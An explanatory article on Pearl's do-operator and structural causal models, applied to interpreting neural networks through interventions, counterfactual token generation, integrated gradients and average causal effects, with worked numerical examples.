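# The do-operator and the choice of intervention in neural network explanation

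## Setting a variable and observing it

The do-operator is mathematical notation for setting a variable to a chosen value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed it in the 1990s. The usual notation of probability can express that someone has learned the value of a variable, but not that someone has set it. Statisticians, epidemiologists and economists use the operator to state what a treatment or a policy would do, and researchers who try to explain how neural networks behave have since adopted it. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, and the do-operator describes exactly what a researcher does when they halt the chain midway, overwrite one of the numbers and let the rest run.

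The notation does not specify which number to overwrite or what to replace it with. Researchers choose differently, and their explanations of the same network can conflict as a result. The notation is easiest to learn from an example without a network.

### Mechanisms and background variables

A structural causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines it in four parts. The background variables, U, represent outside factors that the model does not explain. The model explains the other variables, V. Each variable in V has a function, called its mechanism, that computes its value from its direct causes. The fourth part is a probability distribution P(u) over the background variables. In a model without loops, the values u of the background variables determine the values of all the variables in V, so chance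 enters only through u. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the model's causal diagram.

Pearl's own illustration of setting against observing is a barometer. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, the online reissue of a paper from 1994, compares a person who has read the barometer at x with a person who has set it to x. Ordinary conditioning treats the two reports alike, although only the reading is evidence about an incoming storm. A small model with invented numbers makes the difference exact. Its background variables, u₁ and u₂, are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and it has three mechanisms:

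- Air pressure is low if u₁ is below 0.3, and high otherwise.
- The needle of the barometer shows whatever the pressure is.
- A storm comes if u₂ is below 0.8 when the pressure is low, or below 0.1 when the pressure is high.

The intervention do(X = x) replaces the mechanism of X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. For do(needle = low), we replace the second line with "the needle is low" and keep the first and third lines as they are.

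A mechanism has a direction that an algebraic equation lacks. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) gives the example of a disease x and a symptom y, where y = βx + u. The equation can be solved for x, which makes it look as if the symptom caused the disease. In a structural causal model, the equation for y only assigns a value to y.

### Two answers from one model

The table lists the four combinations of pressure and storm, with the probability of each and the position of the needle when nobody touches it and when somebody forces it low.

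| Pressure | Storm | Probability | Needle, untouched | Needle under do(needle = low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | yes | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | low | low |
| low | no | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | low | low |
| high | yes | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | high | low |
| high | no | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | high | low |

A person who sees an untouched needle at low can discard the two high-pressure rows. The remaining rows have a total probability of 0.30, of which 0.24 is stormy, so the probability of a storm is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. A person who forces the needle low cannot discard any rows, so the probability of a storm is 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31. This is the same as before anyone looks at the barometer, because pushing the needle does not change the weather. Pearl states the general property that an intervention on X can affect only the descendants of X, which are the variables reached by following arrows out of X.

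The same result follows from a formula. If the model has no loops and its background variables are independent, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the direct causes of the i-th variable. Under do(X = x), we remove the factor for X and set X to x wherever it appears in the other factors. Any combination in which X has another value gets probability zero. This rule is called the truncated factorisation. For the barometer, the full product is P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure). Setting the needle removes its factor, leaving P(pressure) × P(storm | pressure). Summing over both pressures gives the probability of a storm, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

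Often an investigator has data on only a few of the variables and wants the effect of X on one outcome Y. The adjustment formula serves that purpose:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) proves the adjustment formula, P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z), for any set of variables Z that meets the two conditions of the back-door criterion. No member of Z may be a descendant of X, and Z must block every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. Air pressure qualifies, because the only path between needle and storm runs back from the needle to the pressure and on to the storm. Ordinary conditioning, P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x), differs only in its weights. Seeing a low needle gives low pressure a weight of 1 and high pressure a weight of 0. Forcing the needle low leaves the weights at 0.3 and 0.7, so the probability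 of a storm is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31.

The last sum requires the probability of a storm when the needle is low and the pressure is high, a combination that never occurs with an exact barometer. The third mechanism gives this probability as 0.1, but it cannot be estimated from weather records. Pearl's guarantee therefore covers only positive distributions, in which every combination of values of the observed variables can occur. If the barometer instead errs one time in a hundred, whatever the pressure, the probability of a storm given a low needle is about 0.78, while adjustment still gives 0.31, now from records alone.

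### Several ways to write one operation

P(y | do(x)) is the probability of the outcome y after the intervention. Pearl defines it as the probability that the modified model M_x assigns to y, where M_x is the original model M with the mechanism of X replaced. Other authors mark the replacement with an arrow, as M with X←x, or with the assignment sign of programming languages. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014), for example, uses M[X:=x].

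A third expression, Y_x(u), refers to a single case. It is the value of Y in the modified model when the background variables have the values u. If u₁ = 0.5 and u₂ = 0.05, the pressure is high, but a storm still comes because u₂ is below 0.1. Forcing the needle low doesn't affect the storm, so Y_x(u) is "storm". No probability is involved until u varies. If one draws u at random from P(u), the probability that Y_x(u) equals y is the population quantity P(y | do(x)).

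Setting can also be described as a kind of observing if the model is enlarged. Pearl adds a switch to the diagram with an arrow into X. When the switch is idle, X follows its old mechanism, and when it is set to do(x), X takes the value x. Conditioning on the switch's position then gives the effect of the intervention. Decision analysts had long represented actions as extra variables of this sort, such as "squeezing the barometer". Pearl objected that they had to foresee every conceivable action and add it to the diagram in advance, whereas the do-operator lets us derive the effect of any of these actions from the existing model.

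All these notations denote hard interventions, which fix X to a constant, whereas a soft intervention replaces X's original mechanism with a different function.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. Association questions are about what we can infer about one variable from observing another, and the joint distribution of the observed variables is enough to answer them. The 0.8 for an observed low needle is one such answer. Intervention questions are about what would happen if somebody set a variable, and the 0.31 is an answer to one of these. Counterfactual questions are about how something that did happen would have gone had one thing been different.

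Suppose the pressure was low and a storm came. Would the storm have come if the pressure had been high? To find the probability, we first use the facts to narrow down the background variables. A storm came under low pressure, so u₂ lies between 0 and 0.8. Next, we replace the pressure's mechanism with the constant "high". Finally, we compute the outcome in the modified model, where a storm requires u₂ below 0.1. The probability is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. On a day about which we know nothing else, do(pressure = high) gives 0.1. The counterfactual probability is higher because the storm that happened is weak evidence that the day was prone to storms.

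The counterfactual probability of 0.125 can change even when the probabilities of all observations and interventions stay the same. Suppose a third background variable, u₃, determines whether a storm occurs under high pressure, independently of u₂ and with the same chance of 0.1. The observational and interventional probabilities are unchanged, but the counterfactual probability falls to 0.1 because a storm under low pressure now gives no information about u₃. Even a perfect experiment on the weather could not distinguish the two models, so answering the counterfactual question requires knowing the mechanisms themselves.

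Nobody knows every mechanism and background condition that determines the weather. For a neural network, a researcher has every mechanism as program code and also knows the input, so computing the counterfactual Y_x(u) takes one more run of the program with one number changed. Questions about how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, and how much is direct, often have this counterfactual form too.

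### From economics to the do-operator

The idea of representing an action by a change to an equation comes from economics. In a 1941 note to the Rockefeller Foundation, the economist Jakob Marschak distinguished forecasting events that nobody controls, which he called "meteorological" inference, from estimating what a government policy would do, which he called "engineering" inference. His colleague Trygve Haavelmo expressed this distinction mathematically in a 1943 article. *The “Meteorological” and the “Engineering” Type of Econometric Inference* (Bjerkholt, 2010) reproduces Marschak's note and the equations from Haavelmo's article.

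Haavelmo began with two variables that influence each other, Y = aX + ε₁ and X = bY + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent random disturbances. He showed that the slope of a line fitted to observed values of Y against X depends not only on a but also on b and the sizes of the disturbances. With a = 0.5, b = 1 and disturbances of equal variance, his formula gives a slope of 0.75. The slope is greater than a because a chance rise in Y also raises X, so a high X is partly a sign that Y was already high. If somebody sets X from outside, the second equation no longer applies and the slope is a, or 0.5.

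Haavelmo then considered a model of consumption, investment and national income in which a government keeps income constant through its own spending. He added a term for that spending to the income equation, letting it vary as needed to hold income constant, and kept the equations for consumption and investment. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, regards this step as the basis of every current formalism for causal inference. Economists and statisticians took a long time to agree on what it meant. As late as 1992, the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth disputed whether a coefficient like *a* has any meaning of its own, and each quoted Haavelmo against the other.

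Strotz and Wold (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, aimed to define when a parameter in a system of simultaneous equations has a causal interpretation. Pearl credits them with the first explicit proposal to "wipe out" the equation of the manipulated variable, instead of adding a term to it as Haavelmo had. Notation for this operation came three decades later and took a few years to settle. Moisés Goldszmidt and Pearl wrote do(X = x) in 1992, and Pearl wrote set(X = x) in 1993. His 1994 paper returned to the *do* notation, with x̂ as a shorthand, but his 1995 article in the statistical journal *Biometrika* used set(x) again.

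The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that a policy may change many things besides its target, some of them unforeseen, and the economists James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil have also objected to altering one equation while the others stay fixed. Pearl answers that when an action has side effects, the person asking about it is responsible for stating a query that includes them. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it offers little help to a government that does not know the side effects of its policy. The objection is much weaker for interventions on a neural network, because software can overwrite one number and leave every other instruction in the program unchanged.

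### What the do-calculus is for

The do-calculus is a set of three rules for working out the effect of an intervention when nobody can perform it and some of the variables are unmeasured. The first rule allows adding or dropping an observation in an expression, the second exchanging an action for an observation, and the third adding or dropping an action. Each applies only if the causal diagram, after certain arrows are removed, shows that the relevant variables are independent. The aim is to reach an expression without the do-operator, which can then be estimated from ordinary data. In one of Pearl's examples, an unmeasured gene may cause both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer. Measurements of tar in the lungs still reveal the effect of smoking on cancer, provided that smoking acts only through tar and the gene does not directly affect the tar. Two pairs of researchers proved in 2006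 that the rules are complete, meaning that if they cannot remove the do-operator, the diagram and the data do not determine the effect. The rules are unnecessary when the model is fully specified, because the truncated factorisation then always gives the answer, as *Quantum Causal Models* (2019) notes in its review of the classical theory. Researchers who have all the weights of a network have such a model, and they use Pearl's do-operator far more than his calculus.

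### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. Each layer is made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. A neuron's activation is the number it produces on a particular input, and the word is also used for the list of numbers that a group of neurons produces.

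Most large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position in the text. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of its starting values and the outputs of all earlier layers. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions. At each position, it computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable.

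## A neural network as a causal model

A feedforward network, in which activations pass only from earlier layers to later ones, already fits the definition of a structural causal model. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a network with two hidden layers as the causal model H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂). The input X is the background variable. The hidden activations H₁ and H₂ and the output Y are the variables the model explains, and the layer functions f₁, f₂ and f₃ are their mechanisms. The network has no randomness of its own, so the input and the intervention together determine every activation.

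*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) states the mapping as a formal proposition. It draws the line between background and explained variables slightly differently, counting the input neurons as explained variables and the background variables as their causes. This makes do(x₁ = 3) an intervention like any other, so the example below follows this version. The probabilities P(u) come from whatever collection of inputs the researcher wants to study. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accordingly defines the causal model as the network together with a distribution of inputs, so the same weights can belong to several causal models.

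### A network small enough to work by hand

The example network has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. ReLU is the name of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The four mechanisms after the inputs are:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- k = ReLU(h₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ + 4k

The background variable u selects one of four inputs, each with probability 1/4.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | k | y |
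|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| (4, 1) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the causal diagram, both inputs have arrows to h₁ and h₂, h₂ has an arrow to k, and h₁ and k have arrows to y. The intervention do(h₂ = 0) replaces the second line of the list with "h₂ = 0". On the input (3, 1), k then becomes 0 and y falls from 8 to 4, while h₁ stays at 4 because it isn't a descendant of h₂.

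Setting and observing give different results here, as they did with the barometer. If we observe that h₂ is 0, we know that the input was (2, 2) or (1, 2), so the average output is 3.5. Setting h₂ to 0 on all four inputs gives outputs of 4, 5, 4 and 3, which average 4. The observed average is lower because the inputs that make h₂ zero also produce smaller values of h₁ on average. The inputs are common causes of both neurons' values, as air pressure is of the needle's position and the storm.

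### Networks with loops

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and feeds its own hidden state back into itself. Take s = ReLU(ws + x), where the s on the right is the state left over from the previous step. A diagram with a single node for s would contain a loop, and a causal model with loops may have several solutions or none. The remedy is to unroll the network in time by giving the state at each step its own variable:

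sₜ = ReLU(w·sₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

With w = 1, a starting state of 0 and the inputs 2, −3 and 4, the states are 2, 0 and 4. The instruction "set the state to 5" is ambiguous here, because setting only s₁ to 5 gives a final state of 6, whereas holding every state at 5 gives a final state of 5.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that unrolling removes the loop but can leave the inputs causally connected. When a network's output at one step serves as its input at the next, setting an early input changes the later ones. They encountered this with a network that was trained on NASA flight recordings and predicted an aircraft's trajectory from its own previous predictions. In an ordinary feedforward network, setting one input leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so they could measure that distribution once from the training data. For the flight network, they had to simulate the rest of each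 trajectory after every intervention. Language models also feed each new token back into the input when they generate text.

### What full knowledge changes

Causal inference is hard in medicine or economics because the investigator doesn't know the mechanisms, can't set most variables cleanly and can't run the same case twice. None of these difficulties applies to a neural network. Answering an interventional question about the example network takes four runs with one line changed, after which the results are averaged. Answering a counterfactual question about one input takes a single run.

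*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) calls the three steps of the earlier storm counterfactual by their usual names, abduction, action and prediction. For a network, abduction, which means inferring the background variables, is trivial if we have the input. If we know only that h₁ was 4, the input could have been (3, 1) or (2, 2) with equal probability, so the output would have been 4 or 0 had h₁ been 0.

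We can also run the code to answer questions that we couldn't answer from any record of activations. The combination h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 0 occurs on none of the four inputs, so the adjustment formula, which needs the outputs observed at each combination, can't be applied. Setting h₂ to 0 on the input (4, 1) produces this combination, and the output is 5.

Some statistical uncertainty remains, because nobody can run a language model on every possible text. Researchers average over a sample, and a different sample would give a somewhat different average. Asiaee uses a standard bound to show that 738 runs are enough to estimate the true average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, provided each run yields a score between 0 and 1 and the number of runs is fixed in advance. This uncertainty comes from the choice of inputs and interventions, not from hidden causes inside the network.

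In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call counterfactual claims about language models "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. A researcher can take one prompt on which the model complied, replace a layer's activations with other values and check whether the model now refuses. They accept that this shows what the replacement would have done on that prompt. Their doubt is best read as a doubt about what the activations mean, because the experiment can't show that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same replacement would work on other prompts. Describing the result in terms of refusal or honesty needs further evidence, even though the computed result is certain.

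### Choosing the variables

The Stanford AI Lab, in a blog post on causal explanation, describes something of a paradox. Researchers know all the causal relations among the parts of a deep learning model, and can explain every operation to a class, but they can't tell from this whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, had made a similar complaint about image classifiers. They granted that a causal model with one variable per neuron is technically correct. But a person wants to ask how the presence of a head affects the detection of a pedestrian, and no single neuron necessarily represents a head. They therefore trained additional networks to compress the activations into a few variables that were easier to interpret, and intervened on those.

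A causal model of a network can have neurons, attention heads, whole layers or directions in activation space as its variables. The network's behaviour doesn't determine which of these to use. Harradon and colleagues show this by imagining two extra layers whose weight matrices are inverses. The second layer undoes the first, so the output stays the same, but the activations between them can be almost any mixture of the original ones.

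In the example network, the first extra layer could compute p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₁ − h₂, and the second could recover h₁ as (p + q)/2 and h₂ as (p − q)/2. On the input (3, 1), p is 6 and q is 2. Setting p to 0 changes h₁ to 1 and h₂ to −1, so y falls to 1. Setting only h₁ or only h₂ to 0 makes y 4. An analyst who uses p and q instead of h₁ and h₂ will therefore describe the same computation with different causes. This choice matters in practice because networks often spread a feature over several neurons.

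Substitution can also remove variables from the causal model. Substituting the mechanism of h₂ into that of k gives k = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1), which is correct for every input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues substitute out all hidden neurons in this way and keep only the inputs and outputs, which is enough for their purpose of measuring each input's effect. The smaller model predicts every output correctly, but do(h₂ = 0) is undefined in it because it no longer contains h₂.

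The granularity of the variables also affects how informative the answers are. Bleher observes that intervening on neurons one at a time mostly reproduces the architecture, since a neuron affects the neurons it feeds into. However, even a known connection can have no effect for a particular input. For the input (2, 2), raising h₂ from 0 to 0.5 changes nothing, because k stays at 0 until h₂ exceeds 1.

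Once the analyst has chosen the variables, do(p = 0) and do(h₂ = 0) each have one correct result, which anyone with the weights can check, so the freedom to choose variables does not make the answers arbitrary. It does give reason to doubt a claim to have found *the* cause of an output if the researcher doesn't say which variables they considered.

### Shared weights and outside causes

Many networks use the same weights in several places, which makes it less clear what counts as replacing a single mechanism. A recurrent network applies one set of weights at every step, and a transformer applies the same attention head at every position in the text. Overwriting an activation at one step or position is straightforward, because the program can leave the other copies of the mechanism unchanged. A change to a weight, however, can apply to one step or to all of them, and the results can differ.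 In the recurrent example, raising w from 1 to 2 only at the second step gives a final state of 5, while raising it at every step gives 6.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, avoid the ambiguity by including the weights as variables in the causal model. Each weight is then a common cause of everything that uses it, and do(w = 2) is a hard intervention that sets the weight to 2 everywhere it is used. A researcher can still change a single step by replacing that step's mechanism, which is a soft intervention.

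A more serious limit is that the model does not represent what causes the inputs. Suppose a bank's network takes an applicant's education and income. Setting the education input to a higher value leaves the income input unchanged, although in the world more education tends to raise income. The intervention correctly shows how the network responds to the altered inputs, but not what it would have decided about the same person after more schooling. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that inputs may share outside causes but do not cause one another. They defend this for images, where someone can paint over one patch without altering the pixels next to it. The assumption is much less plausible for the bank. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) drops it and adds connections among the input neurons, so that changing one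 input can change others. These connections are claims about the world, and reading the network's weights cannot confirm them.

### Replaying the noise in generated text

After a language model computes the probabilities for the next token, separate software called the sampler uses them to draw a token at random. The sampler's noise is a background variable that the input does not determine. Researchers who measure logits or probabilities can ignore this noise because the network computes both before sampling. For questions about the text itself, a counterfactual differs from an intervention because it keeps the noise from the original run instead of drawing it again.

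Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a model's answer that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. An ordinary intervention replaces "blue" with "purple" and lets the model continue with fresh noise, which may produce an unrelated remark, such as thanks for the question. If the sampler instead reuses the noise from the original answer, the continuation can keep the original form and mention lavender in place of the sea. Only the second run shows what the original answer would have been with a different colour.

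Both research groups build the sampler with the Gumbel-max trick. For each token, the sampler draws a number g = −log(−log v), where v is uniform between 0 and 1, and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total. This method selects each token with exactly the probability the network assigns it, and it keeps the noise separate from the network's calculation.

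Suppose that token A has probability 0.6 and token B 0.4, and that the noise is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives about −0.31 for A and −0.42 for B, so A is selected. If an intervention changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, A is selected again under the same noise, whereas fresh noise would select B 30% of the time. If the intervention makes the probabilities equal, B is selected under the same noise.

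Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator during the original run so that they can replay it. Ravfogel and colleagues handle text whose noise nobody recorded. At each position, they draw a plausible total of logit and noise for the token that actually appeared, then draw totals for all other tokens, each constrained to be lower. Subtracting the logits leaves a set of noise values that would have produced the observed text. This is abduction in the full sense, and it yields a distribution over possible counterfactual texts.

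They used the method to look for side effects of edits to a network. One edit to the language model GPT2-XL was meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. With the noise held fixed, an edit without side effects would leave unrelated text unchanged. The continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences changed by 10 to 15% in edit distance, which measures how many characters or words must be altered. Among 75 sentences that did place the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6% of the counterfactual versions moved it to Rome. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the museum's founding date went from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. Comparing two fresh samples could not have separated these changes from the ordinary variation between samples.

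Chatzi and colleagues edited single tokens in answers to 2,000 questions, using two models of about eight billion parameters. Text generated with the original noise stayed closer to the original answer than text generated with new noise. They also had a model invent census records and then changed each person's sex. The median incomes of the invented men and women were identical, but most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women.

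These results depend on the sampler. Another common method places the tokens' probabilities end to end as segments between 0 and 1, then selects the token whose segment contains a random number. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the number is 0.65, which selects B. If the probabilities change to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the same number selects C, even though the probabilities of B and C rose equally. The Gumbel-max sampler would still have selected B. The two samplers give the same probabilities under every intervention but different counterfactuals, like the two weather models with and without the extra background variable.

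Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice of Gumbel noise with a theorem. If a sampler adds independent noise from one distribution to each logit and picks the token with the largest total, only Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities when there are more than two tokens. They concede that this form of sampler is a convention borrowed from the psychology of choice. A researcher who generates the text can record which sampler ran. For text from an unknown sampler, the counterfactual depends on an assumption about the sampler that more output could not test.

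### The variable and the value

Once the network, the input and any noise are fixed, do(X = x) has a definite result for every X and x, but the result depends on the choice of X and x. On the input (3, 1), setting h₂ to 0 lowers the output from 8 to 4, while setting it to 3, its value on (4, 1), raises the output to 12. Setting h₁ to 0 also gives 4, but through a different path in the network. The Stanford AI Lab post says that the nature of the intervention is "left wide open, and different choices give us different methods". Deleting an input feature means setting it to zero, and shuffling a feature across examples means setting it to a series of random values. Other methods set a hidden activation to zero, to a slightly altered version of its own value or to the value it had on another input. All these methods use the same operator but differ in the variable they set and the value they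 give it.

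## Setting one input: perturbations, gradients and average effects

The simplest intervention on a network changes one input and leaves the others alone. Suppose we want to explain the output for a case u, and α is a new value for the input xᵢ. The individual causal effect is the output after the change minus the output before it:

y_{xᵢ=α}(u) − y(u)

In the example network, the input (3, 1) gives an output of 8. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output to 1, so the effect is −7. Setting x₂ to 0 raises the output to 11, so the effect is +3.

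Occlusion, an early method for explaining image classifiers, makes a large change of this kind. The researcher covers one patch of the image, which sets all the pixels in that patch at once, then records how far the classifier's score falls and repeats this for the next patch.

If we set xᵢ to its own value plus ε, divide the individual effect by ε and let ε shrink to zero, we get the partial derivative of the output with respect to xᵢ, which is one component of the gradient. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore treat perturbations and gradients as special cases of the individual causal effect.

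The effect of a small change can poorly predict the effect of a large one. Near (3, 1), the example network computes y = 5x₁ − 3x₂ − 4, so its gradients are 5 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. If the gradient for x₁ stayed constant, lowering x₁ by 3 would reduce y by 15, but y falls by only 7 because k reaches zero on the way and can't fall further. At (2, 2), the gradient for x₁ underestimates the effect. It is only 1, yet raising x₁ by 3 increases y by 11 because k becomes positive.

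### Adding up gradients along a path

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients to deal with this problem. The method needs a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here F is the network's output as a function of its inputs. Each value of t corresponds to an intervention that sets the inputs to a point on the line and then changes one of them infinitesimally. The contributions of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

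For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (3t, t), and k stays at zero for the first half. The gradient for x₁ is 1 in the first half and 5 in the second, so its average is 3. Multiplying by the distance of 3 gives a contribution of 9. The gradient for x₂ is 1 and then −3, so its average is −1, and multiplying by the distance of 1 gives −1. The two contributions sum to 8, the full difference in output.

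Chattopadhyay and colleagues object to integrated gradients using the example f(a, b) = ab with the baseline (2, 2). For the input (3, 5), the method assigns 3.5 to a and 7.5 to b. For (3, 100), it assigns 51 to a and 245 to b. They call this misleading because a has the same value and baseline in both cases, and they attribute the entire change in the output between the two inputs to b.

That is true of the change from (3, 5) to (3, 100), but integrated gradients compare each input with (2, 2), where a differs as well. Moving a alone from 2 to 3 adds 2 to the output, and moving b alone from 2 to 5 adds 6. Moving both adds a further 3 as a joint effect, and integrated gradients give half of this to each feature. When b is 100, the joint effect is 98, so a's half grows to 49. The equal split is a convention, and Shapley values also need a rule for dividing joint effects.

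The individual causal effect of a depends on b too. Setting a back to 2 lowers the output by 5 when b is 5 and by 100 when b is 100. The example therefore shows why an attribution shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of a feature, but it doesn't show an error in integrated gradients.

### The average causal effect

Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed in 2019 to remove the dependence on the other inputs by averaging over them. Their average causal effect is

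E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

where E stands for the average over the chosen distribution of inputs. The average is easy to compute if inputs do not cause one another. In that case, each input is a function of the background variables alone, xⱼ = fⱼ(u). The intervention replaces only fᵢ, so the other inputs keep their joint distribution, including any correlations among them, and

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] = Σ f(α, x₋ᵢ) P(x₋ᵢ)

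where x₋ᵢ stands for all inputs except xᵢ and the sum runs over their values.

In the example network, the two inputs with x₂ = 1 have outputs of 8 and 13, so observing x₂ = 1 gives an expected output of 10.5. Setting x₂ to 1 on all four inputs gives 8, 13, 3 and 2, which average 6.5. The overall mean is 7, so x₂ = 1 is associated with above-average output when observed, but setting it lowers the average. The observed figure is high because x₁ happens to be 3 or 4 whenever x₂ is 1.

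The sign also depends on the baseline. Chattopadhyay and colleagues subtract the average of E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] over values of α drawn uniformly from the input's range, instead of the overall mean. For x₂ between 1 and 2, the expected output after the intervention is 7.5 − α, which averages 6, so the effect of x₂ = 1 becomes +0.5 instead of −0.5. Their baseline is better for learning how the output depends on x₂, because it compares setting x₂ to 1 with setting it to other values, whereas subtracting the overall mean compares it with not intervening.

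The table gives four measures for the input (3, 1).

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | −3 |
| Change in output when the input is set to 0 | −7 | +3 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 9 | −1 |
| Average causal effect of the input's value, uniform baseline | 0.83 | 0.5 |

All of these numbers are correct, but they compare the input with different alternatives, so confusing them leads to false statements about the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims from published applied papers that standard attribution methods do not support, including the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. In this example, integrated gradients assign 9 to x₁, but raising x₁ from 3 to 4 adds 5 to the prediction.

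Statisticians had long used the same average, called partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To make a partial dependence plot, one sets an input to each of a range of values on every example and plots the average prediction for each value. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen prove in *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) that such a plot shows the input's direct effect on the prediction, with the other inputs held at their observed values. According to *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024), the plot estimates the input's effect on the real outcome only if the remaining inputs satisfy the back-door criterion.

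### Computing the average, and early tests

An exact average requires running the network on every example for every value of α. To save time, Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate the network near the average input μ with a second-order Taylor expansion, which uses the first and second derivatives. The first-order terms cancel in the average, leaving

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(H · C)

The i-th entry of μ is α. H is the matrix of second derivatives at μ, C is the covariance matrix of the inputs with the entries for xᵢ set to zero, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of the product. For networks with many inputs, the method estimates the last term from small steps in a few directions instead of computing H. On a classifier of handwritten digits, this cut the time per computation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds.

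They then fit a polynomial in α, which they call a causal regressor, to the results. It gives the effect at any value of the input, and integrating it gives the baseline. In a network that classified irises, the curves showed that small petals moved the prediction towards one species and large petals towards another. They say no other attribution method can give this global view, but partial dependence plots already did.

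The expansion assumes smooth activation functions, but the iris network used ReLU, whose second derivative is zero wherever it exists. The correction term is therefore zero, and the method returns the network's output at the average input. In the example network, the estimate for do(x₂ = 1) is 5.5, while the true average is 6.5.

Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, object that the 2019 method requires access to the network's structure and parameters. They instead estimate the effects from pairs of inputs and outputs, using statistical methods designed for observational data. However, the 2019 method needs that access only for the derivatives in its Taylor approximation. Anyone who can submit their own inputs can set xᵢ directly and average the outputs, without the assumptions that observational methods require.

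Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested their method on a recurrent network with a single hidden neuron. The first three numbers of each sequence were near 1 for one class and near −1 for the other, and the rest were noise around zero. The network reached 98.94% accuracy. For the first three inputs, their method gave effects of 0.48, 0.72 and 0, while integrated gradients gave 0.51, 0.28 and 0.2. To check which was right about the third input, they replaced each in turn with noise, using a million test sequences. The predictions changed in 1,956, 9 and 0 cases, respectively.

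They conclude that the network never uses the third input and that correlations between the inputs distorted the integrated gradients result. The evidence does not support conclusions this strong. All three inputs carry the same information, so replacing one could change nothing even if the network used it, and replacing the first changed only 0.2% of predictions. The formula for integrated gradients does not contain the distribution of inputs, so correlations cannot enter the calculation. If the network ignored the third input, the gradient with respect to that input would be zero everywhere, and so would its attribution. The attribution of 0.2 suggests that the third input does affect the output somewhere on the path, where the first two are weaker.

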